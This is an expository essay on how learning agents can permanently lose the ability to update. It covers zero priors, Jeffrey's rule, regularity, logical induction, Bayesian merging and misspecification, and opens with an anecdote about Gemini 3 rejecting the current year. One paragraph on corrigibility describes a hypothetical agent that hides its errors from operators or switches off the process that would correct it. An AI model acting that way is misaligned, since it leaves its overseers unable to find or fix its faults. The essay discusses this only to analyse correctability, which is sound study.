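# When Learning Agents Can Permanently Lose the Ability to Update

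## What it means for a learner to stop updating

A learning agent is a system that changes what it believes, or how it acts, in response to what it observes. Statisticians, philosophers and machine learning researchers mostly study how quickly and how well such agents learn, and less often how they stop learning. An agent that keeps a false belief despite repeated evidence against it may just need more evidence, or it may be unable to change no matter how much evidence it gets. These two cases can look the same for a long time, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the agent updates on evidence.

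The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into a small example in November 2025 while testing Google's language model Gemini 3. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it the date, it refused to accept that the year was 2025. He then showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, but its replies, as Storyboard18 described them, called all of this fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the headlines, gave the right date and apologised. Other Gemini models behave similarly. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind studies this disbelief about dates as a trait of the family, using 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents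 dated 2026.

While the search tool was off, more screenshots could well have kept failing to change the model's answer, but an observer would have been wrong to conclude that nothing would change it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule. An agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives a hypothesis before taking in the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability it gives afterwards. Updating by this rule is known as conditionalisation, and it treats the evidence as certain once observed. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is a multiplication:

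posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In an example from growingswe's *One coin in a thousand*, someone picks a coin at random from a thousand, of which 999 are fair and one has two heads. The prior odds that the coin has two heads are 1 to 999. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds. Ten heads in a row bring them to 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. Ten more heads bring them to over 1,000 to 1.

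Evidence changes the odds only through its likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however much evidence there is. Strong evidence can also leave a low probability low. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare statistics lecture, a condition affects 1 person in 15,000, and an eye finding is ten times as likely in people who have it. After a doctor sees that finding, the odds of the condition are still only about 1 to 1,500.

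One can read the Gemini episode in these terms. If a trickster would produce fake headlines from 2025 about as readily as an honest user would produce real ones, each screenshot has a ratio close to 1, and a thousand screenshots provide little more evidence than one. A search the model runs itself is harder to fake. This is only an analogy, since neither news account suggests that the model computed such ratios.

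### Policies, rewards, weights and softmax

Many learning agents have a policy, the rule or probability distribution by which an agent chooses its next action or output, rather than a list of hypotheses with probabilities attached. A language model's policy can be described at two scales. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the model's predicted distribution over next tokens as the policy. The choice of scale affects how probable an action is. If each token in a 100-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

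A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to find a policy that earns the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. For a language model, the reward scores the response to a prompt. Unlike a correct answer, a reward gives direct information only about the action the agent took. An agent that keeps taking the same action can therefore learn a lot about that action but gets no direct information about the others.

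A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs by means of a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are; where there is a reward, the loss can be the expected reward with its sign reversed. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step the other way:

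new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The procedure repeats with new data, often millions of times. Everything the network retains from training is stored in its weights, and new training data can change them only through steps like this one. If the gradient is zero, the step does not change the weights.

The last stage of many networks is a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of option i is

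pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It takes the exponential of each score, which is always positive, so no option gets a probability of exactly zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) describes this as a limitation for some uses and proposes a replacement that can return exact zeros. *EntmaxKV* (2026) uses the same difference between softmax and functions that can return exact zeros in the attention step of language models, which weighs earlier tokens against one another.

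Softmax probabilities are always positive, but they can be tiny. If two options have scores 20 points apart, softmax gives the lower one a probability of about 2 in a billion. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, so the support of a softmax distribution includes every option. Its practical support, meaning the outcomes likely enough to appear in a stated number of samples, may contain only a few. Engineers sometimes set very small probabilities to zero after the softmax, a practice that Martins and Astudillo mention, and this removes those options from the support.

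How fast an option can recover from a near-zero probability depends on the training signal. If the data include the correct answer and the network gives it probability p, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss on that answer's score is p − 1. This is close to −1 when p is close to zero, so the upward push is strongest where the network is most wrong. If the network learns from rewards instead, the push on an option's score is p × (the option's reward − the average reward), which shrinks along with p. The same network with the same scores can therefore correct itself quickly from labelled answers but hardly at all from rewards.

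### When an agent counts as having stopped

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal test for whether an agent has stopped learning. The test starts from a chosen set of fixed behaviours, such as every possible setting of a network's weights. A learning rule, such as gradient descent, picks one behaviour from the set after each new experience. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history that can really occur, it acts exactly like one member of the set forever. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates this as permanently adopting one of the fixed behaviours.

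Whether an agent has stopped updating depends on which behaviours count as fixed. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as searching through infinitely many different sets of behaviours, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the set. This matters in practice for language models. If each setting of the weights counts as one behaviour, a model whose weights no longer change has stopped learning. Its answers still depend on the text in its prompt, though, so a search result can change an answer in the middle of a conversation. Whether training can still change the weights is a separate question from whether evidence in the prompt can still change the answer, and a model may respond well to training but badly to evidence in its prompt, or the reverse.

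Stopping need not be a fault either. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the common practice of training an agent and then freezing it before deployment. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had a fixed policy by the time it played him. A checkers program that has provably solved the game would gain nothing from more experience. Behdin and colleagues argue that many other systems face a world too large and changeable for this approach, and should keep learning wherever a reward signal is still available. Their examples include Cursor Tab, a code completion tool whose developers release a new model and gather data for the next update every one and a half to two hours. A frozen agent has stopped because its developers decided it should, and they can restart the training, so the harder cases are those where everyone assumes the agent is still learning.

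### Three places where updating can fail

Consider an agent that keeps betting that a coin is fair when in fact it has two heads.

One possibility is that the agent's starting assumptions prevent its belief from moving towards the truth, even though it sees every head and applies Bayes' rule correctly. It may have given the two-headed coin a prior of exactly zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Or its hypotheses may not include the truth, a condition called misspecification. If the agent considers only a fair coin and a coin biased towards tails, a long run of heads will make it more and more certain that the coin is fair.

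An agent may also stop updating because it never collects the evidence. A dozen heads would change its mind, but each flip costs money, and the agent expects to learn nothing worth the price. Neither its prior nor its learning rule needs repair. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. This is broader than the usual meaning in machine learning, which is a neural network's ability to learn new things from further training. An agent that acts the same way whatever it observes has zero plasticity. So does any agent, however adaptable, in an environment whose observations carry no information. A score of zero in one environment therefore doesn't show whether the problem lies in the agent or in the evidence available to it.

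The remaining possibility is that the agent's update mechanism is faulty. The agent began with a sensible prior, flips the coin and sees heads, but its belief doesn't change. Someone, or the agent itself, may have rewritten the update rule so that every head counts as a likelihood ratio of 1. In a neural network, earlier training can cause a similar fault unintentionally, by leaving the weights in a state from which further gradient steps achieve little.

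All these agents keep betting that the coin is fair, but they respond differently to interventions. If someone shows them a dozen flips, the agent that would not pay for flips changes its bet, while the agent with the zero prior and the agent with the altered rule do not. Replacing the zero prior with a small positive one is enough to let that agent learn from the heads, but the agent with the altered rule needs its old rule back. Real systems can combine these faults. A policy that rarely takes an action gathers little evidence about it, so the agent's belief about that action may not change even if evidence could change it.

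### Permanent loss, slow learning and obstruction

An agent has permanently lost the ability to update on some matter if no amount of evidence would change its belief or behavior. If a large but finite amount would be enough, the agent is a slow learner. The amount needed depends heavily on the mechanism. The softmax example gave a probability of about 2 in a billion. If that is a Bayesian's prior that a coin has two heads, 29 heads in a row will bring it past even odds, because every head doubles the odds. If it is the probability of an action that the agent must try before any reward can reinforce it, the agent will need an average of about 485 million attempts to take the action once. Neither loss is permanent, but a training run of a million attempts would almost certainly end before the agent tried the action, and the engineers would see an agent that does not change. A claim about slow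 learning is therefore useful only if it specifies how much evidence or how many attempts the agent will get.

Claims of permanence are harder to support. If an agent fails to change over a million steps, the experiment shows only that a million steps were too few under those conditions. Showing that the agent can never change requires a proof, or a good enough understanding of the mechanism to rule out later change. The definition from Abel and colleagues requires the agent's behaviour to match forever, which no experiment can observe. They also list weaker versions that involve finite histories, high probability or approximate agreement, which are closer to what experimenters can check.

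Whether an agent can still update also depends on the kind of evidence, as the Gemini episode suggests, and on who is trying to change the agent. A loss can be permanent in the sense that the agent cannot recover through its own learning, even though its developers can reverse it by restoring an earlier copy of the weights or replacing the prior.

An agent can also be able to learn and still obstruct correction. Correctability is the degree to which a limited amount of corrective evidence or training still changes what an agent believes and does. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept, and not to obstruct, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. If a hundred corrective examples would change an agent's behaviour, but the agent hides its errors from its operators or switches off the process that would deliver the examples, it lacks corrigibility even though its correctability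 may be high. The reverse is also common. A frozen checkers program learns nothing from its games, but its owners can switch it off or replace it whenever they like. An experiment showing that further training still changes a model is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would let people carry out that training.

The nine cases range from an idealised Bayesian to agents that learn what people want. The same questions apply to each: where the updating fails, whether any finite amount of evidence would restore it, what outsiders can do to prevent or reverse the loss, and whether the agent obstructs them.

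## A Bayesian that gives a true hypothesis probability zero

A zero prior is the simplest way for a learner to lose the ability to update for good, and the proof takes one line. Written with probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero whatever the evidence, so the posterior is zero too. That posterior becomes the prior for the next observation, so the probability of H stays at zero after any finite number of observations. Similarly, if H has probability one, its negation has probability zero, and no evidence can raise the probability of the negation or lower that of H.

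The proof assumes that P(E) is positive. When an agent sees something it gave probability zero, such as tails from a coin it was certain had two heads, the rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. An agent certain that a coin is fair stays certain however many heads it sees, and the rule always gives it an answer, because a fair coin can produce any finite run of heads.

### Small priors and zero priors

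A very small prior only delays learning, whereas a prior of zero prevents the agent from ever learning that the hypothesis is true. Suppose each observation doubles the odds of the true hypothesis, as heads did for the two-headed coin. A prior of one in a million then reaches even odds after about 20 observations, a prior of one in a trillion after about 40, and a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after about 333. The number of observations grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(H), so even an absurdly low prior causes a delay that most agents could tolerate.

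The statistician Dennis Lindley turned this into a practical rule, which he called Cromwell's rule, that reserves probabilities of zero and one for statements that are logically false or true. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change his mind.

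Software can give a hypothesis probability zero by accident. The usual 64-bit number format has a smallest positive value of about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ and rounds anything much smaller to zero. A probability that starts near one and halves with every observation becomes exactly zero after about 1,075 observations, and from then on the program behaves like an agent with a zero prior. Programmers avoid this by storing the logarithm of the probability.

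### Evidence the agent cannot take back

An agent that follows Cromwell's rule at the start can still assign zeros later, because conditionalisation creates them. Suppose an agent watches a two-headed coin through a camera, and after twenty heads it is nearly sure that the coin has two heads. Then glare makes the camera report tails. If the agent conditions on "the coin landed tails", the probability of the two-headed hypothesis drops to zero, since a two-headed coin cannot land tails. Neither ten thousand further heads nor an engineer's note explaining the glare can raise it again, because the agent now gives probability zero to every possibility in which that toss came up heads. It can believe that the camera is unreliable and still be certain that this reading was right.

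The agent could instead condition on the weaker claim that the camera reported tails. If the camera is wrong 1% of the time, it reports tails with probability 0.01 for a two-headed coin and 0.5 for a fair one, so a mistaken report of tails divides the odds that the coin is two-headed by 50. Each later report of heads multiplies those odds by 1.98, so six such reports more than reverse the drop. This design is better whenever the designer can describe the sensor and its errors.

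Often nobody can state exactly what they learned from an experience. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Jeffrey gives the example of a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and think the two about equally likely. When you hear the voice, you become about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound changed your mind, but you couldn't put it into words, so you have no sentence to condition on.

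Jeffrey's rule, which he called probability kinematics, handles such cases. Experience changes the probabilities of a set of exclusive alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on from their old values to new ones, and the rule carries the change over to every other hypothesis:

new P(H) = P(H | E₁) × new P(E₁) + P(H | E₂) × new P(E₂) + …

The conditional probabilities on the right are the old ones. Let H be the hypothesis that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, and suppose you gave it 0.9 if the reader was Olivier and 0.1 if he was Gielgud. Hearing the voice lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If one of the alternatives gets a new probability of one, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation. The rule is correct only if the experience leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, a requirement called rigidity. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* also considers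 updates in which the conditional probabilities change.

With this rule, the agent at the camera could become 98% sure of tails instead of certain. The two-headed hypothesis would keep 2% of the probability it would have had after a head, and further heads could raise its probability again. Jeffrey extended this idea into radical probabilism, the view that experience never has to make anything certain.

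Jeffrey's rule avoids creating new zeros but can't remove existing ones. If P(H) is zero, then P(H | E₁), P(H | E₂) and the rest are all zero, and so is any weighted average of them. Making H one of the alternatives doesn't help, because Jeffrey requires every alternative to start with a positive probability. The rule also takes the new probabilities as given, so if a faulty sensor module reports that tails has probability one, the agent again becomes certain of something it can't revise.

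Allowing for uncertain evidence also doesn't guarantee that an agent can reverse an update when it learns that the evidence was unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an objection by Jonathan Weisberg. An agent that considers the lighting irrelevant to a jelly bean's colour looks at the bean and becomes more confident that it is red. Jeffrey's rule, applied to "red" and "not red", preserves that irrelevance, so when the agent later learns that the lighting was tricky, its confidence in red does not fall. Another look in better light could still lower it, so the loss isn't permanent. The agent could also avoid the problem by applying the rule to combinations of colour and lighting, but then its designer has to foresee which background conditions will matter.

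### The dispute over regularity

Some philosophers hold that a rational agent gives every possibility a positive probability, a principle called regularity. It goes further than Lindley's advice because it covers every possibility the agent cannot rule out, including ones nobody would think to list. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended regularity in 1980. Easwaran reconstructs and rejects their arguments in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014).

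Lewis wanted an agent to be able to condition on anything it might learn, but conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. He also thought it unreasonable to start out so that no evidence could ever persuade you of something possible. Skyrms added that if your probability for A is zero, you should regard it as fair to promise someone a dollar if A is true and charge nothing. But you could lose a dollar that way and could not gain anything.

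The main obstacle to giving every possibility a positive probability is that there can be too many of them. Of any set of mutually exclusive possibilities, at most 9 can have a probability above 1/10, at most 99 a probability above 1/100, and so on. Every positive number is above one of these thresholds, so all the possibilities with positive probability fit in a single numbered list. But no numbered list, even an infinite one, contains every number between 0 and 1. An agent that thinks a coin's bias could be any value in that range must therefore give almost every exact value probability zero.

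These zeros do less damage than the one on the two-headed coin. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over all biases gives zero to a bias of exactly 0.5. After a million tosses, half of them heads, it is about 95% sure that the bias lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it still gives exactly 0.5 probability zero and always will. The agent fails the test of absolute continuity, because it gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, which a fair coin is certain to produce. Yet its forecasts of the next toss are excellent, since it gives heads a probability of one half. A designer who cares about exact fairness can give it a positive prior probability. With a prior of 0.1 on exactly 0.5 and the rest spread evenly, the same million tosses raise the odds of exact fairness to about 89 to 1. A zero on the exact truth may therefore be harmless for prediction, as long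 as the hypotheses close to the truth together have positive probability.

Lewis and Skyrms instead proposed giving such possibilities infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to build a consistent number system, the hyperreals, that contains infinitesimals.

Timothy Williamson's objection to infinitesimal probabilities uses two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever, with the second coin starting one second after the first. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin's tosses form the same kind of sequence, so its probability of always landing heads should also be x. Its tosses happen at the same moments as the first coin's tosses from the second one onwards, so the probability that the first coin lands heads on all of those later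 tosses should be x too. But the first coin has an even chance of heads on its opening toss, so x is half that probability, which makes it 2x. If x = 2x, then x is zero and can't be a positive infinitesimal. A defender of infinitesimals has to reject one of the two steps that set a probability equal to x, and some do, arguing that sequences starting at different times can differ in probability.

Easwaran reports Alan Hájek's complaint that nobody could ever specify which infinitesimal an agent has. Easwaran himself argues that an agent's beliefs depend on its physical state, which real numbers seem able to describe. But standard set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that any function turns real numbers into infinitesimals, and he finds it implausible that the link between a brain and its beliefs should depend on that axiom. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*,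 proves that for any fixed set of probability values, even one that includes hyperreals, some possibilities must get probability zero if there are enough of them. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments*, considers arguments of this type mistaken. A defender of infinitesimals can at least reply that Pruss fixes the values before choosing the possibilities, and that one could instead choose a richer set of values for each problem.

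Easwaran also points out that an infinitesimal multiplied by 2, or by any finite power of 2, is still infinitesimal. An agent with an infinitesimal prior on the two-headed coin can therefore see heads forever without reaching odds of one in a billion, let alone even odds. Only evidence that had an infinitesimal probability could persuade it. This seems to rule out infinitesimals as a practical solution for a learning agent, since they may record that it regards something as possible but don't let it learn from ordinary evidence.

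Easwaran concludes that rational agents may give some possibilities probability zero. Lewis charges that such agents are stubborn, and Easwaran replies that this depends on whether events of probability zero can be evidence. If they can, a better definition of conditional probability lets an agent learn from them. If they can't, the agent isn't being stubborn, because it could never get the evidence it disregards. This reply works well for exact biases but is less convincing for the two-headed coin. There the evidence is an ordinary run of heads, which has positive probability throughout, and the agent sees it and learns nothing.

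### Conditional probability without division

The better definition that Easwaran has in mind goes back to Karl Popper, who took conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues for the same change. He proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many trouble spots, which are real possibilities with a probability that is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing. A Popper function assigns a value to P(A | B) even when P(B) is zero, subject to a multiplication law:

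P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

An agent can then assign probability 0.5 to heads given that the coin is exactly fair, even though it assigns probability zero to the coin being exactly fair.

One way to build such an agent is to give it a ranked list of probability functions, an approach known as lexicographic probability. The agent acts on the function at the top. When it learns something, it removes every function that gave the evidence probability zero and conditions the rest on that evidence. Suppose the top function is certain that a coin has two heads, and the next one divides its probability between a fair coin and a coin biased towards tails. If the coin lands tails, ordinary conditionalisation is undefined, but this agent drops the top function and acts on the second, conditioned on tails. It is no longer certain that the coin has two heads, and its probabilities for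 the fair coin and the biased coin have both risen from zero.

A ranked list of probability functions helps the agent recover only if the evidence had probability zero under the top function. Suppose the top function gives probability one to the coin being fair, and the second gives probability one to it being two-headed. Every finite run of heads has a positive probability under the top function, so the agent never discards it, and the second function never affects its forecasts. The agent also still can't recover from a misread sensor. After it conditions on "tails", every remaining function gives tails on that toss probability one, so none allows for the reading being wrong. Easwaran suggests that giving up an earlier certainty of that kind calls for a separate theory of belief revision. The approach also takes more design work, since someone has to write the fallback beliefs in advance.

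### Adding hypotheses later

Scientists sometimes come to believe theories they had never considered before. When Einstein proposed general relativity in 1915, most physicists had never assigned it a probability. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent already has and has no step for adding a new one. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

A common proposal is to add the new hypothesis while keeping the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent has two theories in the ratio 1 : 2 and adds a third, making the ratio 1 : 2 : x. If x is 1, the old theories fall from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/4 and 1/2, and the new one gets 1/4. Economists call this reverse Bayesianism, after work by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø on agents whose awareness grows. It is the reverse of ordinary conditionalisation,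 which would return the agent to exactly its earlier probabilities if it later ruled out the new theory.

This rule lets an agent add a true hypothesis that it had left out. As it stands, the rule can't help with a hypothesis that the agent considered and gave probability zero, because keeping the ratios among existing hypotheses also keeps that zero. To fix that, someone has to break the rule and enter the hypothesis as if it were new.

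The choice of x is also left open, and it matters a great deal when the agent already has data. Suppose an agent has seen 30 heads before it thinks of a two-headed coin. If it gives the new hypothesis odds of 1 to 999 against the fair coin and counts only future tosses, it needs ten more heads to reach even odds. If it treats 1 to 999 as the odds it should have had at the start and then counts the 30 heads, the odds are already about a million to one in favour. The second procedure is plainly more sensible, but it isn't conditionalisation, because the agent already gives the 30 heads probability one and conditioning on them again changes nothing. A similar difficulty arises with Einstein, who became more confident in his theory when he worked out that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. To do the same, the agent has to keep its old data,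 or a good enough summary, and be able to work out how probable the data would have been under a hypothesis it didn't have at the time.

Something also has to prompt the search for a new hypothesis. An agent can reserve some probability for "none of the above", but that option makes no definite predictions, so its likelihood ratio is hard to compute. In practice, people often notice that all their hypotheses predict badly and start looking for another. An agent that learns what people want needs a similar check, in case its prior over rewards omits the true one. Even then, probability theory doesn't guarantee that the agent will think of the right hypothesis.

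### Logical induction

A different approach is to replace Bayes' rule with a procedure that can raise a probability from zero. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, developed one for uncertainty about mathematics, where an agent may be unsure of a statement simply because it hasn't had time to work out the answer. They treat the agent's probability for each statement as the price at which it buys and sells shares that pay $1 if the statement is true. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

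Logical inductors can break Cromwell's rule on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an agent whose prices were all set to zero on day 23 would still qualify as a logical inductor. The zeros don't last, because the agent looks each day for prices that traders cannot exploit, rather than multiplying the previous day's prices by a likelihood ratio, which would keep a zero at zero.

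The main result, non-dogmatism, is that if the agent's axioms do not disprove a sentence, the sentence's probability converges to something above zero. The proof imagines a trader who starts with a dollar. When the price of the sentence falls below 1/2, the trader spends 50 cents on a share. Below 1/4 the trader spends 25 cents on another, then 12.5 cents below 1/8, and so on. If the price kept falling towards zero, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares for one dollar in total. Since the axioms don't disprove the sentence, it remains possible that each share is worth a dollar. The trader would then have unlimited possible profits at a risk of one dollar, which the definition forbids, so the price cannot go to zero.

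Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting probability is at least a constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, so the bound is higher for simpler sentences. The result extends to infinite sets of axioms, provided that a program can list them and they are consistent with what the agent already accepts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out the practical benefit that an agent without unjustified zeros can condition on sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved and still get a coherent result.

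The guarantee's main weakness is that it holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, with poor bounds on how fast it converges. The definition allows any finite number of bad days, so an agent could give a true sentence probability zero for a million days and still satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't protect against false axioms. If the agent accepts a misread sensor as an axiom, its axioms disprove "the reading was wrong", and the probability of that sentence goes to zero in the limit, just as it would under conditionalisation.

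## Bayesian forecasts that never reach the truth

Like the guarantee for logical inductors, the best-known guarantee for ordinary Bayesian agents holds only in the limit. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a Bayesian agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if its prior meets one condition. An agent can violate that condition without ever seeing anything it considered impossible. The violation sometimes makes no practical difference, but it can also leave the agent permanently confident in wrong forecasts.

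### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The theorem compares two probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, the true distribution Q and the agent's distribution P. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 if P and Q are identical, and 1 if some event is certain under Q but has probability zero under P. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The agent can misjudge how likely events are, as long as it doesn't rule out any event with positive true probability.

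Blackwell and Dubins proved that under this condition the distance between P and Q, both conditioned on the observations so far, goes to zero with probability one under the true distribution. The agent's forecasts then become accurate for all future events at once, including those that depend on the infinite future.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio between truth and agent, which is the probability of the data so far under Q divided by its probability under P. If Q generates the data, this ratio cannot shrink to zero, and absolute continuity prevents it from growing without limit. A standard convergence theorem then shows that it settles at a finite positive number. If the two forecasts still differed a lot about some future event, finding out whether the event happened would multiply the ratio by a factor well away from 1. The ratio no longer changes that much once it has settled, so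 the forecasts must have become close.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that absolute continuity is necessary for an agent's forecasts to merge with the truth in this sense, provided the agent gives every finite sequence a positive probability. The paper also shows that the theorem depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some theories of rational belief, including Leonard Savage's, do not require this rule. Without it, two distributions can agree about every finite run of observations and still disagree about the infinite future. An agent that gives each of them a probability of one half satisfies absolute continuity, but no data can favour either, so its forecasts never merge with the truth.

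### Forecasting the next toss and the infinite future

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and an agent spreads its prior evenly over all biases between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2) by Bayes' rule. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses this is 0.5998, and it converges to 0.6 as the tosses continue.

As with the fair coin in the previous section, the long-run frequency is certain to equal the true bias exactly, but the agent gives this probability zero. The total variation distance between the agent's forecast and the truth therefore stays at 1, its maximum, however accurate the forecast of the next toss becomes.

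Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, study both kinds of convergence, motivated by games and economies in which people learn over time. Strong merging, the kind Blackwell and Dubins proved, requires forecasts about the whole infinite future to converge. Weak merging requires only that forecasts of the next observation converge, which implies that forecasts of any fixed number of observations converge too. According to *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014), Kalai, Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky justified weak merging through calibration tests, which compare forecasts with observed frequencies.

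The difference shows up in long-range forecasts. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, someone who knows the bias is 0.6 gives about a 96% chance that the next million tosses will contain between 599,000 and 601,000 heads. The agent gives about a 5% chance, because it still thinks the bias could easily be 0.59 or 0.61. More tosses will fix this forecast, but the agent will always get some longer-range forecasts wrong. An agent that cares mainly about the near future loses very little.

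Putting a positive prior on the exact bias, which worked for exact fairness, also gives strong merging. If the true bias is 0.6 and the agent puts 1% of its prior on exactly 0.6 and spreads the other 99% evenly, it assigns every event at least 1% of the event's true probability. It therefore assigns zero probability only to events whose true probability is zero. If 60% of the tosses land heads, the agent's probability that the bias is exactly 0.6 reaches 50% after about 15,000 tosses.

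This works only if the designer happens to pick the right number. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that the evenly spread prior merges weakly with every coin, but that no agent can merge strongly with all of them. Each bias has its own long-run frequency, these frequencies are mutually exclusive, and exclusive events can all have positive probability only if they fit in a numbered list. A designer can still cover every bias that a computer program can calculate, since those fit in such a list. Solomonoff's prior applies the same idea to every data source that a program can simulate and merges strongly with all of them, but no program can compute this prior exactly.

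Even perfect forecasts can leave the question of interest unanswered. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, retells an example by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz. Two agents want to know whether a machine is of type A or type B, and they share a test whose reliability is unknown. Ann is nearly sure that the test is right 70% of the time, and Bob is nearly sure that it is right 90% of the time. Each spreads the small remaining probability evenly over all other values. They test the machine repeatedly, and 70% of the results point to A. Ann becomes nearly certain of A. Bob sees two explanations, a type A machine with a 70% reliable test or a type B machine with a 30% reliable test. He had considered both reliabilities equally unlikely, so his belief about the type ends up where it started. Ann and Bob now make the same forecasts, but further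 tests of this machine will not bring them to agree about its type. Testing a machine whose type they already know would quickly resolve the disagreement.

### Certainty about the wrong hypothesis

A misspecified agent, whose hypotheses do not include the truth, can fail even at forecasting the next toss of a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.9 towards heads and starts out finding them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.4 against 0.9 by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by about 2.67. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the odds in favour of 0.4 are about 2 × 10²¹ to 1. The agent will keep forecasting heads with a probability of 40% for as long as the coin lands heads half the time.

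Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. A misspecified agent's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a coin with true bias p and a hypothesis of bias q, the divergence is

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average amount per toss by which the log likelihood ratio moves in favour of the truth over the hypothesis, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the fair coin, the divergence is about 0.02 nats for a bias of 0.4 and about 0.51 for 0.9. Liang shows that the log odds between two hypotheses grow at the difference between their divergences, here about 0.49 nats per toss.

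The hypothesis with the smallest divergence can be numerically farther from the truth than another candidate. If the true bias is 0.1 and the candidates are 0.01 and 0.2, the agent settles on 0.2, although 0.01 is slightly closer. Heads turn up ten times as often as they would with a bias of 0.01, and each one is strong evidence against that hypothesis. A posterior near one shows only that a hypothesis fits better than the others the agent considers.

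If two hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so with an even prior the odds are 3 to the power of heads minus tails. With a fair coin, that difference is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes every limit in both directions. The agent swings forever between near-certainty of 0.75 and near-certainty of 0.25, and spends little time in doubt. At the 10,000th toss, it has about a 96% chance of being more than 99.8% sure of one of the two wrong biases. Before the first toss, it correctly gave heads a probability of one half, so learning from the data made its forecasts worse.

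### When the truth is in the support of the prior

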